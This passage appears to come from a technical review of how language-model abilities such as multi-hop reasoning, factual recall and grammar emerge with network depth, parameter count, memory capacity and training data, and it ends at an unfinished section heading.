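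Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that sudden jumps in ability are a "mirage" created by the choice of score. Muşat calls the minimum depth "a very strong counterargument" because a network with too few layers cannot solve the problem, whatever score the tester uses.

The ability to solve the whole problem can appear suddenly as layers are added, but this doesn't show that progress towards a solution is sudden. Muşat also trained networks with one to eight layers to output every symbol in the chain, and measured the error for each symbol. Symbols further along the chain needed more layers, so a score that gave credit for each correct symbol would rise over several depths.

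The minimum number of layers is also far too low to explain jumps between large models, since 12 layers satisfy the formula for any chain of up to about 265,000 steps.

Depth was not enough for success in these experiments, either. In a second set of runs, Muşat asked the networks for only the last symbol of a three-step chain. All 64 failed, including those with eight layers. Each input contained four chains, and the final error was above 0.7 in every run. A network that found the four possible answers but could not tell which was correct would do best by averaging them, which gives an error of 0.75. The networks may therefore have learned to find the four candidates but not to choose between them.

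Asking for every symbol gave the networks a series of tasks, each one step harder than the last. In every such run, the error fell for the first symbol before the second, and so on along the chain. Muşat examined a 24-layer network with one attention head per layer. It improved slowly for 450 passes through the training data, then abruptly formed a pair of heads that found the first symbol. Three more heads followed, each using the earlier ones to reach further along the chain. Muşat suggests that ordinary text may help models in the same way because it contains tasks of varying difficulty. If so, whether a model learns to follow long chains depends on the easier problems in its training data as well as on how many layers it has.

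### Running the same layers several times

A network can also become deeper without any new parameters. In a looped transformer, the output of a block of layers goes back in as its input, so running three layers four times gives a depth of 12. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared such networks with ordinary ones on two tasks: adding as many as 32 three-digit numbers, and following hops through a string of letters, as in the experiments by Sanford and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the hardest setting of each task. Guessing would score at least 25 percent on the letter strings.

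| Layers in the block | 32 numbers, run once | 32 numbers, looped to depth 12 | 32 hops, run once | 32 hops, looped to depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 49.0 | 99.5 |
| 2 | 38.8 | 99.5 | 59.4 | 99.8 |
| 3 | 60.7 | 96.6 | 73.0 | 99.5 |

Ordinary networks scored 100 percent with 12 separate layers and 99.6 percent with 6, so the looped networks nearly matched them with a fraction of the parameters. Running a single layer 12 times raised its addition score from 0 to 99.6 percent without adding parameters. This is the clearest evidence that depth can produce an ability. But each loop also adds computation, so the comparison separates the effect of depth from that of parameter count, but not from that of computation per answer.

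On a third task, depth helped a great deal, but the improvement was gradual. Saunshi and colleagues generated school-style math problems written in symbols, where each quantity depends on others. Guessing would score about 14 percent. One layer scored 24.5 percent when run once, 52.3 percent when run twice, 69.9 percent when run four times and 73.2 percent when run eight times. An ordinary eight-layer network also scored 73.2 percent.

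The same researchers trained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. They compared a standard model, which had 24 layers and a billion parameters, with looped models that repeated a block of 4 to 12 layers to reach the same depth. The looped models were worse at predicting text and recalling facts, as expected from their fewer parameters. On reasoning tasks they came much closer to the standard model, and sometimes did better. Across the benchmarks, accuracy grew with the logarithm of the depth, so each doubling added about the same number of points, and there was no threshold at which accuracy jumped.

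*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) shows how one design can produce both sudden and gradual improvement. Chen trained a network that runs a single layer as many times as the user chooses, and tested it on three tasks.

In the first task, the network must say whether a path leads from one point to another in a map of one-way links. Chen allowed each point to attend only to its neighbours, so information could travel only one link per run. With one run too few, accuracy was 50 percent, which is chance level, but with enough runs it was perfect or nearly perfect on paths of up to eight links. The restriction on attention guarantees this jump, because the starting point cannot affect the result until information from it arrives.

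The second task was to evaluate nested expressions made of "true", "false" and logical operators. The network could attend to any part of the expression, and accuracy rose gradually with the number of runs. The third task used shuffled sentences about family relationships. On chains of five relations, accuracy was 69.8 percent after one run and 81.7 percent after 12. Ordinary language models aren't restricted to attending to the next link in a chain, so they are more like the networks in these two tasks.

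Even with the restriction in place, the network at its original width of 128 fell to chance on paths of 10 links, however many times it ran. When Chen doubled the width to 256, the network solved 84 percent of them.

Chen also found that feedback at every run can do harm. This does not contradict Muşat, whose networks were learning to output each intermediate symbol. Chen's had to give the final answer after every run, even the early ones, before the necessary information could have arrived. They learned to guess from other features of the map and scored 65 to 69 percent on 12-link paths after a single run, where following links alone would score about 50. Those networks never learned to follow 10-link paths.

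### Two hops in models trained on ordinary text

Most language models learn from general text rather than from millions of practice questions about a closed world of people. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested what they learn about two-hop reasoning this way by training 64 models from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The models had 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters and 24, 26 or 32 layers. Some were transformers, and the rest were recurrent.

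The test is a very simple two-hop question. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then states which of them shares a birth year with each of three others. To complete a sentence such as "Bob was born in the year of", the model must find whose birth year Bob shares and then find that year, without writing anything in between. All the facts are in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to remember facts about the world. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3 percent.

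As a baseline, Allen-Zhu gave the models five people's birth years and asked for one of the years. Every model scored at least 99 percent, so they could all read the format and find a stated fact. On the two-hop question, almost all scored within five points of chance. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, scoring about 50 percent, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

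A model would score 50 percent if it worked out only one answer in four and guessed the rest, or if it only ruled out one of the three years for each question and guessed between the other two.

The transformers scored at chance with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters and above chance with 8 billion, which is the beginning of a jump. But this is hard to attribute to depth. Even the smallest of these models has 24 layers, and the three-layer networks that Yao and colleagues trained could answer two-hop questions. The recurrent models with 8 billion parameters stayed near chance, although they have 32 layers, as many as the transformers of that size.

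Allen-Zhu's explanation is that the training text does too little to teach models the skill. In earlier experiments, transformers with under 100 million parameters learned to follow chains when their training data had plenty of examples. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-hop examples early in training, and expects that larger models may not need them.

Some models can follow longer chains. Muşat gave several large language models chains of equations like the one above and asked for only the answer. The prompts also contained other chains, so the models couldn't simply pick the only number. They were almost perfect on chains of up to five steps, and also did very well on five-step chains of sentences such as "Bob lives with Alice". So failure on the birth-year test doesn't reflect a general limit of transformers.

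### Do larger models use their extra layers?

If larger models reason better because they are deeper, their extra layers should do some of the reasoning. Csordás, Manning and Potts doubted this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025). According to *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), Csordás and colleagues found that the second half of a model's layers changes its vectors much less than the first half, and that skipping later layers does less damage than skipping earlier ones. They also found no evidence that models use later layers to combine intermediate results on multi-hop questions. Hu and colleagues (2025) found no consistent relationship between a problem's difficulty and how much of its depth a model used.

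Curth and colleagues thought these studies might have missed an effect because they averaged over all the tokens in long answers and controlled difficulty only loosely. They instead used short family stories, with between 2 and 10 hops, that end just before a one-word answer. In one, Michael's son is John, John's sister is Elizabeth, and the model must say how Elizabeth is related to Michael. They tested models with between 120 million and 14 billion parameters using the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the vector at an earlier layer to show which word the model would predict if it stopped there.

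In most of the smaller models, correct answers began to appear at the same layer for short and long stories, and accuracy was poor. In some of the larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers appeared several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones, so these models seem to use more of their layers on harder problems.

Models that spread harder problems over more layers are not necessarily deeper than models that fail to do this. Qwen2.5-7B does it with 28 layers, the same number as Qwen2.5-1.5B and eight fewer than Qwen2.5-3B, so extra depth doesn't explain its ability. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers but only 1.5 billion parameters.

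The last layers can lose an answer that earlier ones had found. On 10-hop stories, the logit lens gave up to 50 percent accuracy at the middle layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, but only 10 percent at the last. The model often ended by predicting a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that this is partly because later training had adapted it to a different format. Testing only the model's output would have greatly underestimated how often its earlier layers had found the answer.

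Curth and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 family stories. Models of every size learned to solve new stories of up to 10 hops. The original models already had enough layers for the task but needed more training on it. The stories do allow some shortcuts, because adding a brother or sister to a chain often leaves the answer unchanged, and the long stories contain many siblings.

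How the models used their layers depended on how they were trained, and using more layers for harder problems did not mean a model was better at them. When the researchers adjusted all the parameters, the models spread harder stories over more layers but did worse on stories longer than those in training. When the researchers adjusted only the attention parameters, through a small set of added numbers, the models found answers at about the same depth for every story length and could also handle stories of 11 to 15 hops.

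### Why did chain-of-thought prompting need large models?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting only in models with about 10²³ FLOPs of training compute. On mathematical word problems, the gain first appeared in a LaMDA model with 68 billion parameters. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, it first appeared in PaLM with 62 billion. In smaller models, chain-of-thought prompting made no difference or made the answers worse. Writing out steps lets a model go beyond the limits of a single forward pass, so it should have helped shallow models at least as much as deep ones.

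Depth does not explain this threshold, because if the small models had failed for lack of layers, writing out steps would have helped them. More likely, the steps they wrote were bad. Once a model writes down a wrong intermediate result, the rest of its answer builds on it, so writing out steps helps only if the model usually gets each one right.

In an experiment that supports the same conclusion, researchers added explanations to the solved examples in the prompt but put them after the answers. A model that copies this format answers before it explains, so it can't use the forward passes spent on the explanation to work out its answer. This method also helped only at large scale, in DeepMind's Gopher model with 280 billion parameters. The larger models were apparently better at learning from explanations in a prompt, whether or not they could write out their reasoning before answering.

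Training a model to write the steps makes the threshold much lower. In work cited by Wei and colleagues, Nye and colleagues fine-tuned LaMDA models to write their working while adding eight-digit numbers. Writing the steps helped models with as few as about 40 million parameters and 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, less than a thousandth of the compute at which prompting began to help with word problems. Training doesn't explain all of this difference, because adding by a fixed procedure is easier than solving word problems.

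## Can room for more facts produce a jump?

In the birth-year test and the family stories, the prompt contained every fact the model needed. Wei and colleagues' memory explanation is about exam questions, which usually don't supply the facts. But Wei has also used limited memory to explain why the loss falls smoothly with scale, since a somewhat larger model can store somewhat more facts. For the same limit to cause a jump, something has to turn steady growth in memory into a sudden rise in the score.

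### Where a transformer keeps its facts

Each layer contains a small network, called an MLP, that processes every token's vector separately. On the usual account, the MLPs act as a lookup table. Some of their parameters detect a combination such as "Ann" and "birthplace", and others add the answer, "London", to the vector. If so, the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of facts.

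Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe another arrangement, in which the vector for a person contains the answers. It is the sum of separate vectors for the person's birthplace, occupation, native language and so on, and the MLP only picks out the part that the question asks about. For N people and R kinds of fact, the number of entries in each vector needs to grow only in proportion to R log N, so going from a thousand people to a million roughly doubles it.

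Small transformers learned this arrangement in training. In one experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the MLP and gave the network suitable new vectors for the people. The network then answered questions about a new set of facts without further training, which a lookup table of the old facts could not have done.

However, this does not create room for more facts. The network needs one vector per person, so the list of vectors grows with the number of people, and the network has about as many parameters in total as a lookup table. In full-size models, a name often spans several tokens, so it has no single entry in the list. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may build a vector for the person instead.

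### How many bits fit in a parameter?

Researchers measure a model's memory in bits. A fact with n equally likely values carries log₂ n bits, so a birthplace chosen from 200 cities carries 7.64. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used this measure in 2024, in an earlier part of the *Physics of Language Models* series. They trained models on invented biographies of between 10,000 and 10 million people, with randomly chosen details:

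| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birthplace | 200 | 7.64 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |

The facts about each person therefore amount to about 47.6 bits, plus a few for the name. The biographies also give the city where the person works, but this adds no information because the employer determines it.

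To find how many of these bits a model had learned, they measured its loss on only the words that state the facts. This measure includes partial knowledge. A model that gives the right university a probability of 1/300 has learned none of the 8.23 bits, while one that gives it a probability of 1/2 has learned 7.23 of them.

When every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, whatever their depth or width, as long as they had at least two layers. Models without MLPs did about as well, so attention can store facts too. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

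*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, for data with no meaning. Morris and colleagues trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings of 64 tokens. Each token came from a list of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits, and each string carried 704. Since random strings contain no patterns, a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. To measure memorisation, they calculated how many bits it would take to write down the strings with the model's help and subtracted this from the strings' total bits. As they added strings, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for the parameters raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision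 was not used for storage.

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small transformers that memorised random labels stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Part of the difference between 2 and 3.6 bits may come from the biographies' varied wording, which the models had to learn along with the facts. The experiments also used different model sizes and amounts of training, so there is no single number of bits per parameter. But in all three experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, without any sudden increase.

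### Three ways to test the same knowledge

Steady growth in memory can produce steady or sudden gains on a test, depending on the questions. Suppose there are a billion facts of 50 bits each. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs 25 billion parameters to store them all, and a smaller model stores a proportional share. The table gives the scores on three imaginary tests where guessing earns nothing.

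| Parameters | Facts equally common, % | Some facts far more common, % | Four facts per question, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.1 | 68 | 0.0 |
| 250 million | 1 | 78 | 0.0 |
| 2.5 billion | 10 | 89 | 0.01 |
| 12.5 billion | 50 | 97 | 6 |
| 20 billion | 80 | 99 | 41 |
| 25 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first test includes every fact equally often, so the score equals the share of facts stored. This score grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and any score that does so seems to rise late when parameters are plotted on a logarithmic axis.

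On the second test, the most common fact comes up twice as often as the second most common, three times as often as the third, and so on. If models store the common facts first, even a small one does well, and each tenfold increase in size adds about 11 points.

The third test uses questions such as "What is the combined population of the cities where these two authors were born?", which requires two birthplaces and two populations. If the model has stored a share s of the facts, and storing one doesn't make it more likely to have stored another, it can answer a share s⁴ of the questions. In general, the score is sᵏ for questions that need k facts, whether the model looks them up in a chain or separately. A model that has stored half of the facts scores only about 6 percent on the four-fact questions, so the curve is flat and then steep even on a linear axis.

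### When facts compete for room

The illustration assumes that a model uses all its memory for the facts on the test. In practice, those facts are a small part of the training text, and the model must also predict the rest. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this competition for memory can produce a jump.

Researchers mixed 320,000 invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens. The smaller models recalled almost none of the biographies. Beyond a certain size, accuracy quickly rose above 60 percent. That size was smaller when biographies made up more of the text. Similar jumps appeared in the loss on biographies, so strict scoring was not the cause.

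The small models had enough raw capacity to store the biographies. If these biographies carry about as many bits as those Allen-Zhu used, all 320,000 come to about 15 million bits, which would fit in about 8 million parameters. A 70-million-parameter model could hold nine times as much. Yet when biographies made up 20 percent of its training text, it learned almost none of them, even after Gu and colleagues extended the training until each one had appeared about 3,000 times.

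Their explanation is that training favours whatever lowers the total loss most. Suppose the loss on web text is C + A·M^(−α), where M is the memory used for web text and A, C and α are constants. One more bit of memory lowers this loss by αA·M^(−α−1), a gain that shrinks as M grows. A bit spent on biographies lowers the loss on biographies by p, the frequency with which each fact appears in them, no matter how many bits the model has already spent there. If biographies make up a share r of the training text, the two uses of memory are equally valuable when

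r·p = (1 − r)·αA·M^(−α−1)

In a smaller model, each bit of memory reduces the loss more when it is used for web text, so the best use of memory leaves out the biographies entirely. In a larger one, all additional memory goes to biographies until the model has stored them. The rise is steep because the biographies take up only 15 million bits, a small part of the memory of a model this size. If the training text contained only equally common facts, there would be no competition for memory, and Gu and colleagues prove that the loss would fall in a straight line as memory grows.

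If the argument is right, a model may also learn more facts when it is shown fewer, because each one then appears more often. Gu and colleagues confirmed this with a 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million biographies. The model scored 40 percent on the full set when it was trained on 56 percent of the biographies, but close to zero when it was trained on 62.5 percent.

Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had already found a related effect when they mixed biographies with useless text. When each fact appeared 100 times and there were seven useless tokens for every useful one, models stored about a twentieth as many useful bits. Putting a special token before every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of about two. The models had enough memory for the facts, but the mixture of text determined how much of that memory they used to store facts.

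### Rare facts

Some facts appear often in ordinary training text and others rarely, so they should not all cross the threshold together. According to the theory, the frequency a fact needs to be learned is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues tested this with biographies of invented people that appeared at different rates. They measured an exponent of 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28. At the measured exponent, a model 10 times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer.

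They found the same pattern in published models, using PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. They used an article's page views to estimate how common its facts are. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models reached 60 percent accuracy at lower levels of popularity, though the slope differed between families. Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text.

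In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested a wider range of models on 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. The hardest include questions about the work of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 downloadable models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

Li describes the score within a single level as an S-shaped curve that is flat, then rises, then flattens. The curves for rarer facts rise at larger model sizes, and the average of all seven is close to a straight line. Scores could therefore rise fairly suddenly on a test of equally obscure facts but gradually on a broad test of knowledge. However, Li discarded questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one did not, which makes the scores follow capability more closely than they otherwise would.

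Two other results suggest that storage limits these scores. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but their scores followed their total parameters more closely than the number in use, as you would expect if the limit is memory rather than computation. Newer models also recalled no more of these facts than older ones of the same size. Li compares this with a claim by Huang and colleagues that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. At that rate, scores on rare facts should have risen by 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured increase was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

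Even very large models still lack some obscure facts. Li reports that a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one genuine piece of work of researchers with 10 to 50 citations. According to Li, Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

### The MMLU threshold and its fall

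The best-known jump that memory seemed to explain is on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects. In the 2022 results, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with up to about 10 billion parameters scored about 25 percent, which is chance level on four-option questions. Models with 70 to 280 billion parameters scored far higher. Wei and colleagues thought this could mean that broad knowledge requires a model above a threshold between those sizes, at least if the model cannot consult an outside source.

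The results by subject loosely fit this explanation. From the second-largest to the largest Gopher and Chinchilla models, scores rose most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science and mathematics. Subjects that rely on remembered facts might well gain most from extra memory. But science and mathematics questions often also need calculation, so their smaller gains don't show that memory caused the larger ones.

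The threshold's position was also known only roughly, because Chinchilla had no model between 7 and 70 billion parameters and Gopher had none between 7 and 280 billion. The larger Chinchilla model used 66 times as much training compute as the smaller one, so a fairly gradual rise could easily have occurred between them.

Later models have shown that 7 billion parameters are enough. The models that Allen-Zhu trained for the birth-year test were also tested on MMLU. The table compares the ordinary transformers among them with the small models from 2022. The compute figures for the newer models are estimates, calculated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

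| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | MMLU, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 199 billion | 8.5 × 10²¹ | about 25 |
| Gopher | 7.1 billion | 300 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | about 25 |
| Allen-Zhu | 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 8 × 10²¹ | 44.5 |
| Allen-Zhu | 3 billion | 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10²² | 53.2 |
| Allen-Zhu | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² | 60.6 |

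The smallest of the new models scored almost 20 points above chance, with less than a fifth of the small Chinchilla model's parameters and about the same compute. The difference in test format probably didn't favour it, because the 2022 prompts included solved examples before each question, while Allen-Zhu's included none. Each newer score is the better of two training runs, which could raise it slightly but not by 20 points.

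At 2 bits per parameter, a 1.3-billion-parameter model can hold at most 2.6 billion bits, and a 7.1-billion-parameter model 14.2 billion. The smaller Gopher and Chinchilla models could have held several times the knowledge behind the 44.5 percent score, so lack of room cannot explain why they scored at chance.

Training data is a more likely reason. The new models were trained on three to five times as many tokens as the small 2022 models. Quantity alone may matter less than this suggests, because doubling the tokens to 2 trillion raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score by only one point. The new models' text was also carefully filtered, and a language model had rewritten some of it. In earlier experiments that Allen-Zhu describes, models often could not answer a question about a fact that was repeated 100 times in identical words, but could when the text expressed it in several ways.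 Filtering also reduces the amount of useless text that competes with facts. It isn't clear how much each of these differences contributed without an experiment that changes one at a time. The small 2022 models may also have stored more facts than a multiple-choice test could reveal.

Larger models still do better when the data stays the same, but the improvement is gradual. If the newer models guessed whenever they didn't know an answer, they knew about 26, 38 and 47 percent of the answers, from smallest to largest. The largest has six times as many parameters as the smallest but knew less than twice as much. This is much closer to the imaginary test with some very common facts than to the one where the score grows in proportion to size.

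By 2026, models with 7 billion parameters matched 2023 models with 70 billion on tests such as MMLU, but recall of rare facts at a given size had not improved. Li explains this by separating facts, which a model has to store one by one, from skills such as reasoning and following instructions, which better training can fit into fewer parameters. MMLU appears to depend heavily on those skills and on facts common enough for a small model to store.

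### Knowledge tasks in BIG-Bench

Wei and colleagues' lists of BIG-Bench tasks don't support the idea that memory is the main cause of jumps. If it were, tests of knowledge should usually show them, but scores rose smoothly on general knowledge, on questions made from Wikidata facts and on the chemical elements. Scores did jump on Hindu knowledge, which asks about Hindu mythology, and on misconceptions, which asks models to distinguish true statements from popular false ones.

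Rarity could explain part of this. A typical collection of English web text probably contains less about Hindu mythology than about everyday facts, so small models might learn very little of it. The facts in a narrow subject may also be similarly rare, so models would start to learn them at about the same size. A broad set of questions mixes common and rare facts, so scores on it would rise more evenly.

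Rarity is a weaker explanation for the misconceptions task. Popular false beliefs are common in text by definition, and the correct statement can appear many times in a model's training text while the model still assigns the false one a higher probability. A Russian version of the task was even harder, and no model beat chance on it.

Results on proverbs don't fit the explanation either. Models began to beat chance on a task about Swahili proverbs with GPT-3 or LaMDA, but on a task about English proverbs only with PaLM, although English proverbs must be far more common in the training text. The tasks differ in what a model has to do with a proverb, and that may matter more than whether the model has stored it.

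These comparisons are suggestive at most, because Wei and colleagues did not count how often the relevant facts appeared in the training data. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need knowledge tasks that share a format and differ only in how common their facts are.

### Looking facts up instead

A model that can look facts up doesn't need to store them, so access to documents should help most with rare facts. Mallen and colleagues found this in 2023, according to Li. Models relying on their parameters were unreliable on less popular facts, and retrieving relevant text helped them answer correctly where they had failed from memory.

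But looking facts up may help only once a model is large enough. Wei and colleagues report that in the Gopher family, supplying evidence for a fact-checking task began to help only at 7.1 billion parameters. The smaller models were given the facts and did not benefit, so a lack of storage can't have held them back.

Training has since made simple reading possible in much smaller models. Models with 1.3 billion parameters, for example, could find a birth year stated in the prompt almost every time. This skill remains separate from memory for facts. When the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text, Allen-Zhu's recurrent models found the year less reliably than transformers of the same size, although many of them matched or beat those transformers on standard tests of knowledge and common sense.

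## Are grammar and other skills learned suddenly?

Language models have to learn skills as well as facts. If the loss is an average over many small tasks, as Wei suggests, a model could learn each skill suddenly while its loss falls smoothly. The tasks might range from predicting "run" rather than "banana" after "In my free time, I like to" to adding 3, 8 and 4.

### How sudden gains add up to a smooth curve

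Suppose that predicting text requires many skills and that each token depends on only one of them. The most common skill is needed for 1/2 of all tokens, the next for 1/6, the one after that for 1/12, and the kth for 1/(k(k + 1)). A model's loss is 1 on tokens whose skill it has learned and 3 on the rest. Each skill takes up a million parameters, and models learn the most common skills first.

Once a model has learned n skills, the remaining ones matter for 1/(n + 1) of all tokens, so its average loss is 1 + 2/(n + 1).

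| Parameters | Skills learned | Average loss | Loss on tokens that need skill 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 2.000 | 3 |
| 10 million | 10 | 1.182 | 3 |
| 49 million | 49 | 1.040 | 3 |
| 50 million | 50 | 1.039 | 1 |
| 100 million | 100 | 1.020 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1.002 | 1 |

Between 49 and 50 million parameters, the loss on skill 50 falls from 3 to 1. The average loss barely changes, because only one token in 2,550 requires that skill. A test of skill 50 alone would show the jump.

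In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a general theory. They assume that prediction depends on separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which a model has either learned or not, and that models learn the most useful ones first. They also assume that the kth most useful skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

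These assumptions lead to a power law for the loss. When a model has learned n skills, the share of tokens that need a skill it hasn't learned is the sum of k^−(α+1) over every k above n, which is roughly proportional to n^−α. If each skill takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for N/C skills, so the part of its loss that more skills could remove is proportional to N^−α.

Training data can also limit how many skills a model learns. Suppose a model needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. In a training set of D examples, the nth skill appears about D·pₙ times, where pₙ is its frequency. Setting this equal to τ shows that the number of skills learned grows in proportion to D^(1/(α+1)), so the removable loss is proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)). Learning 10 times as many skills takes 10 times as many parameters but 10^(α+1) times as much data, because each new skill is rarer than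 the last.

Michaud and colleagues then trained small networks on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each task, the network received 100 bits and had to compute whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The loss on a single task stayed flat until the network or its training set reached a certain size, then fell abruptly. The average loss over all 500 tasks followed a power law. But the researchers designed the data to fit their assumptions, so the experiment shows only that smooth curves can arise from many abrupt drops.

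### Does ordinary text divide into such skills?

The evidence from real language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of ordinary text. The average loss of the six smaller models followed a power law, but the largest model did not fit the curve. The exponent was 0.083, so a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by about 17 percent.

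The loss on some individual tokens dropped at one model size, as the theory predicts, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on several skills. This explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because a sudden improvement can count as one skill and a gradual improvement as many. They acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process. They also had only one run per size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise.

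"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looked for the skills directly by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouping those whose loss depended on the model's parameters in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing tokens that continued a numerical sequence. If a group's size reflects how often its skill is needed to predict text, the sizes should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but not strong evidence for it.

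Later work supports parts of the theory. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite a study by Chang and colleagues that followed a million tokens through five training runs and found that models learn frequent tokens earlier. They also cite Kangaslahti and colleagues, who grouped training examples by how their losses changed over time and found concepts that a model had learned abruptly without any visible effect on its overall loss. However, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

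*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds on this theory to predict the loss when text is scarce and a model has to read the same documents repeatedly. Repetition does not add new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text there is.

If the theory is right, scores on skill tests should follow the same pattern as scores on tests of common and rare facts, jumping suddenly only when the skills tested are about equally common in text.

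### Grammar in a model of fixed size

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) examines how BERT learns English grammar. BERT is a 12-layer transformer from Google that fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. After training, some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical links between words. For instance, when BERT predicts "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds".

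The researchers trained BERT with three seeds and measured how well its attention matched the grammatical links in newspaper sentences. In all three runs, the match improved abruptly during a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Soon afterwards, scores rose sharply on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than its ungrammatical counterpart. The transitions were still abrupt when the researchers used continuous measures instead of counting correct answers.

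The attention patterns appeared before the grammatical ability, which suggests that they made it possible, and an experiment supports this. Chen and colleagues trained another version of BERT with a penalty for attending to grammatically linked words. After 100,000 steps, it scored 67 percent on BLiMP, compared with 74 percent for the ordinary version, and neither sudden change was clearly visible. Guessing would give a score of 50 percent, so the penalized version had still learned a good deal of grammar by other means.

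A version rewarded for this attention throughout training matched the ordinary BERT on BLiMP but was much worse at predicting text, with a loss of 2.39 instead of 1.77. Penalizing the attention for only the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss, to 1.75, although the advantage faded with longer training. Keeping the penalty for too long prevented the sudden change. Chen and colleagues think grammatical attention competes with other useful strategies early in training.

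### One rule and thousands of verbs

A model can learn a grammatical rule and still make mistakes with particular words. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) examined this with subject–verb agreement, which requires "the dog runs" rather than "the dog run". They trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia and had it choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb.

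BERT had clearly learned something more general than which subjects go with which verbs. It was wrong on only 8.8 percent of natural sentences whose subject and verb had never appeared together in training. A model that had only memorised such pairs would have been wrong on half of them.

The researchers then chose 60 verbs and trained nine versions of BERT on text that contained each form of these verbs between 1 and 10,000 times. Errors fell steadily as the number of examples rose. The model needed about 10 to 100 examples of a form to learn whether it was singular or plural, although in principle one clear example is enough. Probes of BERT's vectors suggested that most of its mistakes with rare verbs came from failing to identify forms as singular or plural, rather than from failing to apply the rule.

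BERT could also choose a common word form over the one the rule required. "Combat" appeared 102 times as often as "combats" in the training text, partly because it is also a noun. In grammatical but meaningless sentences, BERT was wrong 62.5 percent of the time when the incorrect form was at least 16 times more common than the correct one, but only 2.2 percent of the time when the correct form was at least 16 times more common.

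Agreement therefore depends partly on memory, because a model has to learn a fact about every verb form. Even if it learned the rule suddenly, its average score over many verbs could rise gradually as it learned rarer ones.

### Does grammar need more parameters?

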